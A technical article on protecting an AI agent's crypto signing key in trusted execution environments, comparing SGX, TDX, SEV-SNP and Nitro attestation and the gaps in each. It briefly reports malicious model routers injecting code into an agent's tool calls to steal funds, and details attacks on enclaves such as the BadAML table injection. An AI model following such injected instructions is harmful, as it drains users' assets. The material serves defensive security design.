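# Keeping an AI agent's signing key in a trusted execution environment, with remote attestation

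## Signing keys, enclaves and the claim that no operator holds a copy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and calls external tools over many steps with little human supervision. Some agents hold cryptocurrency, which they use to trade, pay for services or manage a treasury. Such an agent signs transactions with a private key, a secret number that lets anyone else who has it sign them too.

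One way to protect an agent's signing key is to keep it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor or hypervisor feature that runs code in memory the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. Developers who do this usually claim that the agent can sign and that no operator has a copy of the key. An operator here is anyone who runs or maintains the agent or its machine, such as the developer, hosting company or cloud provider. To support the claim, developers publish the output of remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what code it has loaded so that a remote party can check it.

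### What the key does

For example, the documentation page *Ethereum accounts* describes an ordinary account on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, as a pair of keys. Wallet software generates a random private key of 64 hexadecimal characters, then uses an elliptic-curve calculation to derive the public key from it. Nobody can work back from the public key to the private one. The account's address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data changes.) To move funds, the software signs a transaction with the private key, and the network checks the signature without receiving that key.

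The network cannot check who produced a signature. Signatures made with a thief's copy of the key are as valid as the owner's, which is why the same page describes the account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys". *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the key a bearer asset and contrasts it with the revocable permissions that ordinary web services issue. A developer can cancel a leaked web service credential, but the main option for the owner of a leaked private key is to move the assets to a new address before the thief does.

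Once a thief has moved the funds, it is mostly too late to recover them. According to *Common misconceptions about Ethereum*, no central authority can reverse a confirmed transaction or freeze an account. That is true of the network itself, but the companies behind the big stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar) can block addresses in their own token contracts. By then, however, the thief may well have swapped the tokens for something else.

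Key theft also accounts for a large share of stolen crypto. According to the analytics firm Chainalysis, cited in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, private-key breaches at centralized services made up 88% of the value stolen in the first quarter of 2025. That quarter included the $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, the largest on record according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). The 88% is a poor guide to a typical quarter because one theft of that size can determine a quarterly percentage almost by itself.

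Suppose a developer runs a trading agent on a rented server. The agent holds $250,000 in stablecoins, most of it other people's money, and its code refuses to sign for more than $5,000 of transfers in a day. An attacker who tricked the agent into bad payments every day would need fifty days to empty the wallet, but one with a copy of the key could take the whole sum at once, because the limit is in the agent's code and the attacker can sign transfers without running it.

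*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains why an agent's key often ends up on a remote server. Key management is fairly easy on a phone or laptop, but agents often need more computing power than those have, so they run on remote machines that may be hostile. The goal is a design that keeps the assets safe even if an attacker takes over the server. One candidate is a TEE. Another is to split the key among several machines that sign jointly, which protects the key as long as most of them stay honest but requires running several copies of the agent.

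If the developer generates the key on a laptop, loads it onto the server and promises to delete the original, nobody can check that promise. A copy might survive in a backup or a log file, and nobody else can tell a deleted copy from a well-hidden one. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* makes this point about both account passwords and keys, and adds that people cannot deliberately forget a credential they have seen. The solution is to ensure that the developer never has the key. Others can then rely on hardware evidence of how the key was created, rather than on a promise to delete it.

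### From loaded code to a signed statement

The usual industry definition of a TEE comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It requires "a level of assurance", which is well short of a guarantee, that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use or alter the code. An enclave is one protected instance inside a TEE. Depending on the hardware, it may contain part of a program or a whole virtual machine (a confidential virtual machine), but the attestation evidence works in much the same way.

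For the $250,000 wallet, it goes like this:

1. The developer publishes the wallet program's source code and builds from it the image that will run.
2. The host loads the image into an enclave. During loading, the platform hashes the code and its configuration. The result is the measurement. If the developer slips in one extra line that emails the key somewhere, the measurement comes out different.
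3. The program starts, draws random numbers and generates the key pair in protected memory.
4. The program hashes the new public key and hands the hash to the platform, which places it in a field called the report data. The enclave's own code decides what goes in this field.
5. The platform combines the measurement, the report data and its own firmware version in one statement and signs it with its attestation key, a private key that belongs to the platform and has nothing to do with the wallet. On Intel hardware the signed statement is a quote; the equivalent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves is an attestation document.
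6. A depositor, anywhere in the world, checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip maker, builds the published source to see whether it gives the same measurement, and confirms that the report data matches the public key behind the wallet's address.

The idea is older than language-model agents. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes a system of software agents that run in Intel SGX enclaves. Each agent generates its key pair inside the enclave and puts the hash of its public key into the quote, as in step 4.

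*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties their standard names. The attester, here the enclave's platform, produces the evidence. A verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. The depositor can do both or leave the appraisal to a service. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, matters most for what follows. It vouches that the device signs evidence correctly and protects its secrets, and the depositor, who has never examined the processor, relies on that assurance.

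According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a passing check gives the relying party evidence that the remote system *was launched* with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE implementation, on up-to-date reference values and on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. The check is not evidence of what happened to the program after launch.

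### Who might want the key

The people who could go after the wallet's key control quite different things.

| Party | What the party controls | Possible route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Source code, builds, updates, configuration | Ship a version that exports the key |
| Host administrator | Operating system, hypervisor, disks, network | Read memory, copy disks, restore an old snapshot |
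| Cloud insider | All of the above across many machines, and sometimes the services that store keys or check attestations | The same, or approve false evidence |
| Person at the machine | Circuit board, memory modules, ports | Tap or alter the traffic between processor and memory |
| Chip maker | Processor design, firmware signing keys, root certificates | Sign leaky firmware, or certify a fake platform |
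| Outside attacker | Whatever the agent reads from the network, perhaps a rented virtual machine on the same hardware | Exploit a bug, or infer secrets from timing and shared caches |

TEEs exist mainly to address the second and third rows. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, names the malicious infrastructure operator, who controls the hypervisor and the cloud's management systems, as the primary adversary the technology targets. Insiders are a current concern in crypto. Fortune describes North Korean workers who got hired by companies, gained privileged access and caused large breaches. An honest hosting company may therefore employ a dishonest administrator, and the developer's own team may also include a dishonest member.

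*Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American research organization MITRE, adds the service that checks attestations to the parties that must be trusted. If a cloud provider runs that service, someone who compromises or coerces the provider can make it pass evidence that should have failed. Depositors who accept the provider's verdict therefore have to trust the provider, which they can avoid by checking the hardware signature directly.

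Published threat models disagree about whether to cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts anyone with physical access among the unauthorized parties. It puts basic physical attacks in scope, including monitoring the memory bus and extracting data from chilled memory chips, but excludes long, invasive attacks on the processor and tampering during manufacture. MITRE excludes all physical attacks on the grounds that the cloud provider guards the building. That is reasonable for a bank renting from a major cloud, but not for an agent wallet if our developer runs the agent on a server in the office, because the person at the machine is then the same operator who is claimed to hold no copy of the key.

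The consortium also aims to make the owner's path to the data economically unviable as an attack. An attack that costs a million dollars makes no sense against this wallet alone, which holds $250,000. It might make sense if one stolen attestation key let the thief forge quotes that many other wallets' key stores would accept.

The outside attacker may not need the key. Coinspeaker's *Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto, Researchers Warn* covers work by University of California researchers on intermediaries that relay traffic between agents and language models. A malicious one can insert code into the agent's tool calls, and in one documented case an intermediary took ether from a researcher's live wallet. An enclave does little against this because, as Forough and colleagues note, a TEE faithfully executes a manipulated agent's flawed plan. The $5,000 limit is meant to cap that kind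 of loss, which could happen even if no operator holds a copy of the key.

### Four conditions behind the claim

For the claim to be true of the $250,000 wallet, all of the following have to hold:

1. The measured code generated the key inside the enclave.
2. That code has no way to export the key.
3. Every stored copy of the key opens only for approved code, and no operator can change the approval alone.
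4. The hardware has held from the moment of generation until now.

An attestation quote ties a public key to a measurement, and the source code behind that measurement shows whether the program made the key itself or accepted one from outside. If it accepted one, whoever supplied it may still have it. Even if the program made the key, an attacker might be able to guess it. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes design patterns for institutions, warns that a platform without a strong source of randomness may produce predictable keys.

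Remote attestation also provides direct evidence about whether the key can be exported, provided somebody reads the code. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe. Code with a deliberate back door still gets a valid quote, and even TEE_HEE, the agent that Nous Research built to demonstrate the technique, had a published feature that would print its account credentials to a log after seven days. MITRE also points out that confidential computing does not make unsafe code safe, so an attacker who exploits an accidental memory bug after launch may reach the key while the launch measurement still matches the expected value. A reader is more likely to spot a problem if the program that handles the key is small.

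Once the key is stored, attestation provides only part of the evidence that no operator can obtain it. An enclave's memory does not survive a restart, so a wallet meant to last needs an encrypted copy of its key outside the enclave and a rule for which code may decrypt it. The rule has to allow for new versions, because the developer will want to ship updates. If the developer alone decides which versions are approved, the developer can approve one that prints the key, even though the old version's quote was valid throughout. A reader can check the rule if it is part of the measured code. Often, though, it is in a cloud service's settings or a registry of approved programs, and the depositor then needs evidence about who controls those. IPTF lists the verifier and the registry among the things that must remain trustworthy for this reason. Keeping no stored copy would remove the problem, but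 any host could then make the $250,000 permanently inaccessible by switching off its own machine.

The hardware condition is the hardest to check from outside. A quote includes the platform's firmware version at the time of signing, which lets a depositor reject machines with known flaws, but it contains no history. If someone copied the key last month through a flaw that the chip maker fixed last week, today's quote shows no problem and the copy still works. If an attacker has extracted the attestation key, the quote itself may be forged. MITRE concedes that its framework cannot detect forged measurements once the silicon's root of trust has failed. The risk is practical, since academic researchers have demonstrated side-channel attacks on several TEE designs.

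An ordinary hardware quote also doesn't tell the depositor where the machine is or who can open its case. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier may want to trust only particular devices in a physically secure place, instead of every device a manufacturer has ever certified. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay, argues that attestation from a big cloud provider amounts to a statement that the enclave is running in the provider's guarded building and "not in somebody's side-channel lab". That statement is useful, but it depends on the word of the provider, which is itself an operator.

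Official and industry advice is cautious. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system. IPTF advises against TEE key managers where the threat model includes strong physical or side-channel attackers, or where custody will outlast the hardware's security lifecycle. It recommends limiting single-enclave deployments to pilots and "warm operational keys", which control a treasury's working funds rather than its reserves. For keys that belong to end users, IPTF considers a TEE under a single operator insufficient and asks for several independent operators who must sign together.

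## Choosing the hardware and what runs inside it

Before writing any code, a developer who wants to keep the $250,000 wallet's key in a TEE has to decide how much of the agent to run inside the enclave and whose hardware to use. The choice of hardware also determines whose signature the depositors will rely on.

### The whole agent or only a signer

Some developers put the whole agent inside the TEE, including the loop that queries the language model, the tools, the memory and the wallet. Agents built with the ElizaOS framework can run this way and derive their keys inside the TEE, mainly through Phala, a service that runs on Intel TDX machines. The ElizaOS documentation describes the TEE as optional and unnecessary for most agents.

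The alternative is a small signing program that the agent calls from outside the enclave. *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), from the developer relations team at the wallet company MetaMask, gives a reference architecture for this. The agent holds an "agent key" that proves its identity but controls no money. A backend passes each request into a Nitro enclave, where the program checks the agent's signature, applies rules such as a daily spending limit, and signs with the account key, which controls the money. The enclave returns only the signature and a record of the decision.

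An attestation of the whole agent can support the claim that published code, not the developer, chose the transfers. If only the signer is attested, the claim is narrower: this program holds the key and signs only within these rules. That is not evidence of who wrote the request. A developer who runs the agent on an ordinary server can read the agent key there and ask the signer for $5,000 every day until the wallet is empty, without ever having a copy of the account key.

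The narrower claim is much easier to check, though, because a signer can be short enough for one reviewer to read in full. A whole agent usually brings a language runtime, web libraries, plugins and many third-party packages into the same protected environment as the key, and much of this code processes text from strangers. ElizaOS promises that keys derived in the TEE cannot leave it, but that is only true if none of this code leaks them. It also describes attestation as proof of "no backdoors", which a quote alone cannot show.

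Updates are also easier if only the signer runs in the enclave. Developers often change an agent's prompts, tools and packages, and each change to the measured code needs a new approval before the new version can recover the key. ElizaOS tells developers to plan for key rotation when they update enclave code. A signer that only checks and signs requests might go months without a change. A developer could avoid the approvals by loading the agent's prompts and settings after launch, but the launch measurement wouldn't cover them, so attestation would provide weaker evidence of how the agent makes decisions.

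If the language model runs on an outside service, as it does for most agents that use a commercial model, the attestation covers the code that sends the question and reads the answer. It doesn't cover the model, the instructions that the service adds, or the answer. The enclave can check the service's certificate to confirm which company it is connected to, but the company could still swap the model or change its output. The problem is worse if the agent reads the model's web address from an unmeasured settings file. The developer could then point the agent at a private server and dictate every trade, even though the key would stay safe and the attestation quote would stay valid.

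Bringing the model inside the TEE would close much of this gap, but a large model needs a graphics processor (GPU), so the GPU would need its own TEE and the link between the chips would need protection. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, a feature for protecting that link, but in 2025 the company was still waiting for operating systems and devices to support it. The developer would also need a model whose weights are available to run, which rules out most commercial ones. Alternatively, the model's provider could run it in a TEE and supply its own attestation, which the agent would have to check before acting on an answer.

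The agent and the signer can also run in separate TEEs. The agent generates its agent key inside its own TEE, and the signer accepts that key only with an attestation of the approved agent. The developer can then no longer easily take $5,000 a day, and the agent's packages stay away from the account key. This setup brings back the stream of approvals, but a bad agent version can take at most the daily limit each day instead of the whole balance at once.

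The wallet should leave out the key export method in MetaMask's design. The enclave encrypts the account key under the agent key and stores the result in an ordinary database. To export the account key, the client requests that encrypted copy and decrypts it with the agent key on its own machine. Anyone with both the database and the agent key can decrypt the account key without the enclave, and in the running case the developer has both. This export method may suit a user who wants to move a personal wallet elsewhere, but however good the enclave is, it breaks the claim that no operator can get a copy of the key.

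### How SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP isolate memory

The three processor-based platforms differ mostly in how much they put inside the boundary. SGX protects part of a program. According to IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes*, the processor reserves a region of memory called the enclave page cache for enclave code and data, and shields it even from the operating system and hypervisor. A signer can therefore leave the operating system out of its trusted code.

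TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. Intel lists support for it from the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors onward. According to *ビットとバイトを超えて*, the Japanese edition of IBM's article, a loader in the firmware checks a piece of Intel software called the TDX module and starts it in a processor mode separate from both host and guest. A trust domain calls this module instead of calling the hypervisor directly, as an ordinary virtual machine would. The module filters each request and passes on only what the hypervisor has to handle, such as scheduling.

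AMD's SEV-SNP also protects a whole virtual machine. The processor keeps a table of which machine owns each page of memory and checks it whenever the host tries to write to a page. A small security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation.

TDX and SEV-SNP can run existing software with few changes, which makes them suitable for running a whole agent. But the guest's operating system and startup firmware are then part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A developer who wants a small signer on these platforms has to build a stripped-down Linux image for it.

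All three encrypt memory as it leaves the processor, but encryption alone only hides the contents. Integrity protection lets the processor detect changes to the encrypted data, and freshness lets it detect when someone has replaced that data with an older, once-valid copy. Freshness matters for a wallet with a daily limit because if an attacker could restore this morning's memory this evening, the signer might count today's spending as zero.

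All three platforms block or detect attempts by host software to change protected memory. Protection is weaker against hardware attached to the memory. Early SGX processors kept a tree of counters and authentication codes over enclave memory and could detect both altered and replayed data, but the tree limited protected memory to a few hundred megabytes at most. Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to its mainstream servers in 2021. Those servers protect far more memory with AES-XTS, a standard disk-encryption method that does not check for replayed data. TDX can add a short authentication code to each block, which detects crude changes but not an old block returned with its old code. SEV-SNP's ownership table restricts software but has no effect on a device tapping the memory bus. AES-XTS also produces the same ciphertext each time the same data is written to the same address, which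 matters for the physical attacks described later.

The signatures also come from different places. On SGX, the program gets a report on its enclave from the processor, and Intel's quoting enclave on the same machine signs it. On TDX, the guest gets a report from the TDX module, and a quoting enclave on the host signs it to produce a quote. The certificates for both lead back to Intel, while those for an SEV-SNP report lead back to AMD. The depositor has to trust the chip maker, its firmware and everything inside the boundary, but not the host's administrator, at least as far as software is concerned.

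### Why AWS is the only trust root for Nitro

Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), use none of these three features. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the customer rents an ordinary virtual machine, called the parent instance. The Nitro Hypervisor then gives part of the parent's memory and processor capacity to a second virtual machine, the enclave. The parent's administrators cannot log in to the enclave or read its memory. The enclave has no disk and no outside network connection, only a local socket to the parent.

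This setup suits a signer better than a whole agent, which would have to send all its web traffic through the parent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the socket became a bottleneck there and that high-throughput workloads slowed severely. A signer exchanges only a few hundred bytes at a time, so the bottleneck should hardly affect it.

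AWS's *Confidential computing*, a blog post on the company's approach, states that an enclave has the same protection from AWS as any other modern AWS machine, and that the extra protection is against the customer's own staff and software. This extra protection is useful for the wallet because the customer is the developer, whom the depositors most want to exclude.

With this attestation, AWS vouches for itself. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes how the hypervisor produces the attestation document and AWS's own certificate authority signs it. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chips on the Nitro cards, AWS engineers write their firmware, and a controller card checks the server's other firmware and loads the hypervisor. Intel or AMD may have made the main processor, but neither signs anything in the document. If AWS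 signed a false attestation, or someone else did so after taking control of its signing keys, there would be no second signature to check it against.

Depositors also can't tell which version of the hypervisor they are relying on. AWS can replace the running hypervisor on a server without stopping its customers' machines, which lets it apply security fixes quickly. The published format of the attestation document has fields for the enclave's measurements, the time, the certificates and optional data from the enclave, but none for the hypervisor's version. A depositor who checks an Intel quote can reject a machine with outdated firmware, but with Nitro has to assume that AWS keeps its machines up to date.

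AWS offers evidence that it deserves this trust. In the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), an AWS engineer, says there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the servers or read customers' memory. He cites a commitment in AWS's service terms and a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, which he says affirmed all of AWS's security claims for Nitro. He also describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026, which has 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that cover, among other things, unauthorized flows of information between virtual machines.

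That is an unusual amount of assurance for a hypervisor. But the proof applies to the code that AWS verified, and a depositor can't check from outside that a particular server runs that code. AWS makes the promises in its service terms to its customer, here the developer, and depositors may have no claim under them. Someone who wants a signature from a company other than AWS can rent SEV-SNP machines from AWS instead. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* says that the signed report from such a machine shows it is running on genuine AMD hardware.

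### Whether Nitro encrypts memory

The Ritual author also claims that Nitro has no memory encryption, but AWS's documents contradict this for most recent machines. *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the processors with memory encryption enabled. Comparing that list with AWS's rules for hosting enclaves gives the following results for some common instance types.

| Instance type | Processor | Memory encryption listed by AWS | Can host a Nitro enclave |
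|---|---|---|---|
| M6g | AWS Graviton2 | Yes, always on | Yes, from 2 virtual processors |
| M6i | Intel Ice Lake | Yes, Intel TME | Yes, from 4 |
| M7i | Intel Sapphire Rapids | Yes, Intel TME | Yes, from 4, except the 16xlarge, 24xlarge and 48xlarge sizes |
| M6a | AMD Milan | Yes, AMD SME | Yes, from 4 |
| M7a | AMD Genoa | Yes, AMD SME | Yes, from 4 |
| M5 | Older Intel Xeon | Not listed | Yes, from 4 |

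The claim may well hold for the last row. AWS's list starts with Graviton2, Ice Lake and Milan, and its rules for enclaves don't exclude older Intel types such as M5. A developer who picks an instance by price could get a valid attestation document even though the instance's memory is unencrypted.

The author's claim that Nitro lacks hardware isolation of the Intel and AMD kind is better supported. TME and SME encrypt the whole server's memory with one key, so the encryption doesn't separate an enclave from the hypervisor. AWS mentions an instance-specific key only for machines with SEV-SNP enabled. The hypervisor isolates the enclave using the processor's ordinary virtualization features, and AWS presents the encryption as an extra defense against physical attacks on the memory. Neither TME nor SME checks the memory's integrity or freshness.

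### What Google and Azure put in between

A developer who rents a TDX machine from a cloud provider gets the provider's software along with Intel's hardware, and the amount of that software varies by provider.

Google adds relatively little. The Ritual author reports that its TDX machines return standard Intel quotes, which anyone can check with Intel's usual tools. However, the virtual machine starts from firmware that Google supplies. Google publishes the firmware binary and signs its expected measurements, but it builds the binary with its own tools and does not publish the source code. A depositor can confirm that a machine started with Google's firmware but would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does. Google also doesn't provide a custody endorsement, a verifiable statement of who physically controls the machine. Its managed service, Confidential Space, issues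 a Google-signed token, but it accepts only containers (packaged applications) and requires the depositor to trust Google's verifier.

Microsoft's Azure cloud puts its own software layer, the paravisor, between the hardware and the customer's virtual machine, so the initial TDX measurement, MRTD, identifies the paravisor. The measurements of the customer's operating system go into a virtual security chip that the paravisor manages inside the protected boundary. A verifier therefore relies on Intel's attestation to check the paravisor, and on the paravisor for evidence about the signer.

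One clear benefit of the arrangement is that the virtual chip's certificates lead to Microsoft and show that the machine is in Azure. Microsoft has also published the paravisor's source code, though the Ritual author points out that outsiders can't reproduce the build and match it to what is running. Checking also takes more work, because a verifier has to follow two sets of certificates, replay a log of the startup process and confirm that the virtual chip belongs with the Intel quote. The depositor can leave this to Microsoft's hosted attestation service, but then has to trust Microsoft's verdict too.

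These details come from a single author with a commercial interest in open TEE networks, and clouds change their products often. The general point doesn't depend on these details, though. A valid Intel signature on a cloud machine means that Intel's hardware measured the software the provider loaded first. If that software is opaque, users still have to trust the provider. Renting a bare-metal server from a smaller host such as OVH removes the cloud's software from the chain of trust, but the quote again doesn't show where the machine is.

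### The end of SGX

Intel narrowed the choice of platform on October 9, 2026, when it announced that it will drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids Xeons and concentrate on TDX, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) also reports that Xeon 7, the product name for Diamond Rapids, will be the last processor with SGX, and describes the decision as an implicit admission that AMD's approach was better for hosting companies. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (2026).

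This won't stop SGX wallets from working, and a two-year pilot could still use SGX. But a developer who starts an SGX signer now is writing for a platform with one more processor generation and perhaps five or six years of support. A wallet that outlives that support will have to keep its key somewhere else, and until then the developer has to keep finding hosts that still offer SGX. That makes SGX a poor choice for a new design without existing SGX code. Giving it up still has a real drawback, because SGX was the only Intel option that kept the operating system out of the trusted code.

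The quoting enclave that signs TDX quotes is an SGX enclave, so processors without SGX will need another way to sign them. A program that checks TDX quotes should therefore keep its signature and certificate checks in a replaceable module.

### A choice for the $250,000 wallet

| Platform | What it isolates | Protection against tampering with memory hardware | Who signs the attestation | Who remains trusted |
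|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of a program | Encryption; no freshness on current servers | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel and the enclave's code |
| TDX | A virtual machine | Encryption with a key for each machine; optional integrity, no freshness | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel, the guest's whole system, and the cloud if it supplies opaque firmware or a paravisor |
| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Encryption with a key for each machine; no cryptographic integrity or freshness | AMD's security processor | AMD, the guest's whole system, and the cloud on the same condition |
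| Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine carved out of another | Server-wide encryption on newer types; no integrity or freshness | AWS | AWS and the enclave's code and system |

The most sensible choice for this wallet is a signer in a Nitro enclave, on an instance type with listed memory encryption, such as M6i. The spending limit should move from the agent into the signer, and the signer should have no function for exporting the key. Depositors then have one small program to read and one certificate chain to follow. The platform's main purpose is to keep out the customer's own staff. Only AWS can issue the attestation, so the developer can't pass off an office server as an enclave.

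This relies entirely on AWS, but the large clouds' TDX offerings don't really spread the trust. On Azure, either Intel or Microsoft could undermine the protection alone, and on Google Cloud, either Intel or Google could. Trusting a second company helps only if both would have to fail before the key leaked. TDX and SEV-SNP do put another company's hardware between a rogue cloud administrator and the key, and some depositors may prefer that to a simpler check. But an AWS insider who stole $250,000 this way would be risking a great deal for a fairly small sum, so the simpler check is the better choice for this wallet.

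If much more money were at stake, splitting the key among signers on different platforms would be better. MetaMask rejected joint signing for its own design because a signature from five machines took four to five seconds. That delay might make a fast trading agent miss some trades, but it would hardly affect an agent that pays a few suppliers a day.

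## Generating the key inside and tying it to an attestation

The Nitro signer chosen for the $250,000 wallet has to create its key in a way that depositors can check later. An attestation identifies the signer only by hashes, so the developer also has to give depositors a way to trace those hashes back to readable source code. Much of the work therefore comes before the enclave starts. The steps on TDX are similar, with some important differences.

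### Building an image that others can reproduce

The developer first publishes the signer's source code and build instructions. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the instructions gets a byte-for-byte identical file. A depositor can then build the signer, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the attestation. If the build isn't reproducible, the measurements will differ even when the developer is honest, and the depositor can't tell from the mismatch whether the cause is a harmless build date or an extra line that emails the key somewhere.

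Most builds aren't reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools write the current time into files, archives store files in whatever order the disk returns them, and package managers download whichever version of a library is newest that day. To make a build reproducible, the developer has to pin the exact version and hash of every component, including the compiler, set all timestamps to a constant, and sort the files in each archive. A test build on someone else's computer before launch is worthwhile, because a dependence on the developer's own machine is hard to notice on that machine.

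On Nitro, the AWS build tool turns a container image into an enclave image file and prints the measurements that the running enclave should have. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* uses a container image tagged "latest" in its example. That is fine for a demonstration, but an image's owner can move a tag to a different image at any time, so the same command could later produce a different enclave. Developers who want others to be able to repeat the build should refer to the base image by its hash.

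A TDX image is harder to reproduce because it contains a whole Linux system. On some clouds, such as Google's, outsiders also can't rebuild the firmware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, even the open-source project that Google's firmware comes from doesn't produce identical builds.

### What the measurement registers contain

Both platforms split the measurement across several registers, each holding a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. In Nitro, these are the platform configuration registers (PCRs). The build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, and anyone who knows the parent instance's details can compute PCR3 and PCR4.

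On TDX, the MRTD register covers the virtual machine's initial contents, which may be little more than the startup firmware. The firmware then measures what it is about to start and adds the result to one of four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Later software can add to these registers too, but can't set them to a value of its choice. Phala's *Attestation Fields Reference* gives the rule for RTMR3:

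RTMR3 (new) = SHA384( RTMR3 (old) ‖ SHA384(event) )

The ‖ sign means the two values are joined end to end. The final value depends on all the events and their order. A malicious program that starts late can add more events, but it can't erase the one that recorded its own start. To check the register, a depositor repeats the calculation on the published list of events and compares the result with the register's value.

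| What a depositor wants to know | TDX quote | Nitro attestation document |
|---|---|---|
| What loaded first | MRTD: initial contents of the virtual machine | PCR0: the enclave image file |
| Which operating system | Usually RTMR1 (kernel) and RTMR2 (kernel settings and startup files) | PCR1: kernel and startup files |
| Which application | Usually RTMR3 | PCR2 |
| Who deployed it, and where | Optional owner and configuration fields, often all zeros | PCR3: the parent's access role; PCR4: the parent's ID; PCR8: the certificate that signed the image |
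| Whether debugging is on | A flag in the machine's attributes | PCRs consist entirely of zeros |
| Which platform software | Security version numbers and a hash of the TDX module | No field |
| When the hardware signed it | No field | Timestamp |
| Space for the enclave's own data | Report data: 64 bytes | Public key, user data and nonce: up to 1,024 bytes each |

The "usually" in the TDX column matters because Intel defines the RTMRs only as registers that software can extend. On Phala's platform, RTMR3 covers an application identifier, the machine's identifier, the source of its disk encryption keys and a hash of the Docker Compose file, which lists the containers to run and their settings. Secret Network's *Intel TDX Attestation Report* describes RTMR3 as covering the root file system and the Compose file. A depositor therefore has to know which platform produced the quote to interpret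 RTMR3.

Checking MRTD alone isn't enough. *Vitra / TEEKit* (2025), a project for checking TEEs from a web browser, points out that the large clouds measure their own firmware before the customer's application loads. Two different wallet programs on the same cloud could therefore have the same MRTD.

The verifier needs to check the debug setting separately, because Intel's hardware will sign a quote for a machine in debug mode. In that mode the host can read the machine's private memory, including any key in it. The measurements may still match what the depositor expects, so a verifier that checks only those would miss the problem. Nitro makes debug mode more obvious by replacing the PCR values with zeros.

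On Nitro, depositors should also not rely on PCR8. It identifies the certificate that signed the image, so it stays the same from one version to the next. AWS recommends it for flexibility, which makes sense for a company that wants to limit its own servers to its own software. But the wallet's developer holds the certificate's private key and could sign a version that prints the wallet key, which would change PCR0 but not PCR8.

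### What a measurement can leave out

A program's behavior can depend on inputs that arrive after the platform has measured it. Suppose the Compose file specifies that the signer reads its daily limit from an environment variable but doesn't set the value. A hash of the file then covers the variable's name but not its value, so the developer could start the signer with a limit of $250,000 instead of $5,000 without changing the measurement.

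TDX has fields that can carry a hash of such settings, but Phala says they are usually all zeros in its deployments. For this wallet, the simplest solution is to write the limit into the source code. If the limit has to be adjustable, the signer can hash the settings it received and include that hash in its attestation. A depositor can then compare it with a hash of the published settings.

Containers that the machine downloads after launch cause a similar problem. If the Compose file specifies "signer:latest", its text stays the same even if the download server returns a different program. The developer could upload a version that exports the key and restart the machine without changing the Compose file's hash. Specifying the image by its hash in the file prevents this. A Nitro image file already contains the application, so it doesn't have this problem unless the signer fetches a plugin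 or script through the parent instance after it starts.

The hardest gap to close involves data that the host supplies during startup. An operating system learns what hardware it is running on partly through the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), a standard under which the firmware passes it a set of tables. Some of these tables contain short programs in a language called AML, which the kernel runs. In a virtual machine, the host supplies the tables.

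*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious host can use these tables to run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. AML programs can read and write memory, and memory encryption doesn't stop them because the guest's own kernel runs them inside the boundary. The host delivers the tables through a channel that the startup measurement doesn't cover, so the attestation doesn't change. The attack worked on both Linux and Windows. Because it exploits a common interface, it isn't specific to Intel or AMD processors.

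If the wallet ran on TDX without a defense against this, the host could read the key from memory even if the signer had generated it correctly and obtained a quote with every field as expected. The claim that no operator has a copy would then no longer hold, even though the published source code contains no way to export the key.

TDX firmware can measure the tables into RTMR0, and Secret Network lists them among that register's contents. A changed table would then change the register, but a depositor who sees an unfamiliar value can't easily tell a malicious table from a harmless one for a larger machine. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how. The cloud provider could help by signing a list of expected values, but this check is meant to guard against the provider.

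Their defense is a sandbox in the guest's kernel that stops AML programs from touching encrypted memory. Ordinary AML code should still work because it only needs to control devices, which use unencrypted memory. In tests on 18 configurations of confidential virtual machines from AWS, Azure, Google and Oracle, the sandbox blocked the attack and legitimate AML code ran normally. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and occur mostly at startup.

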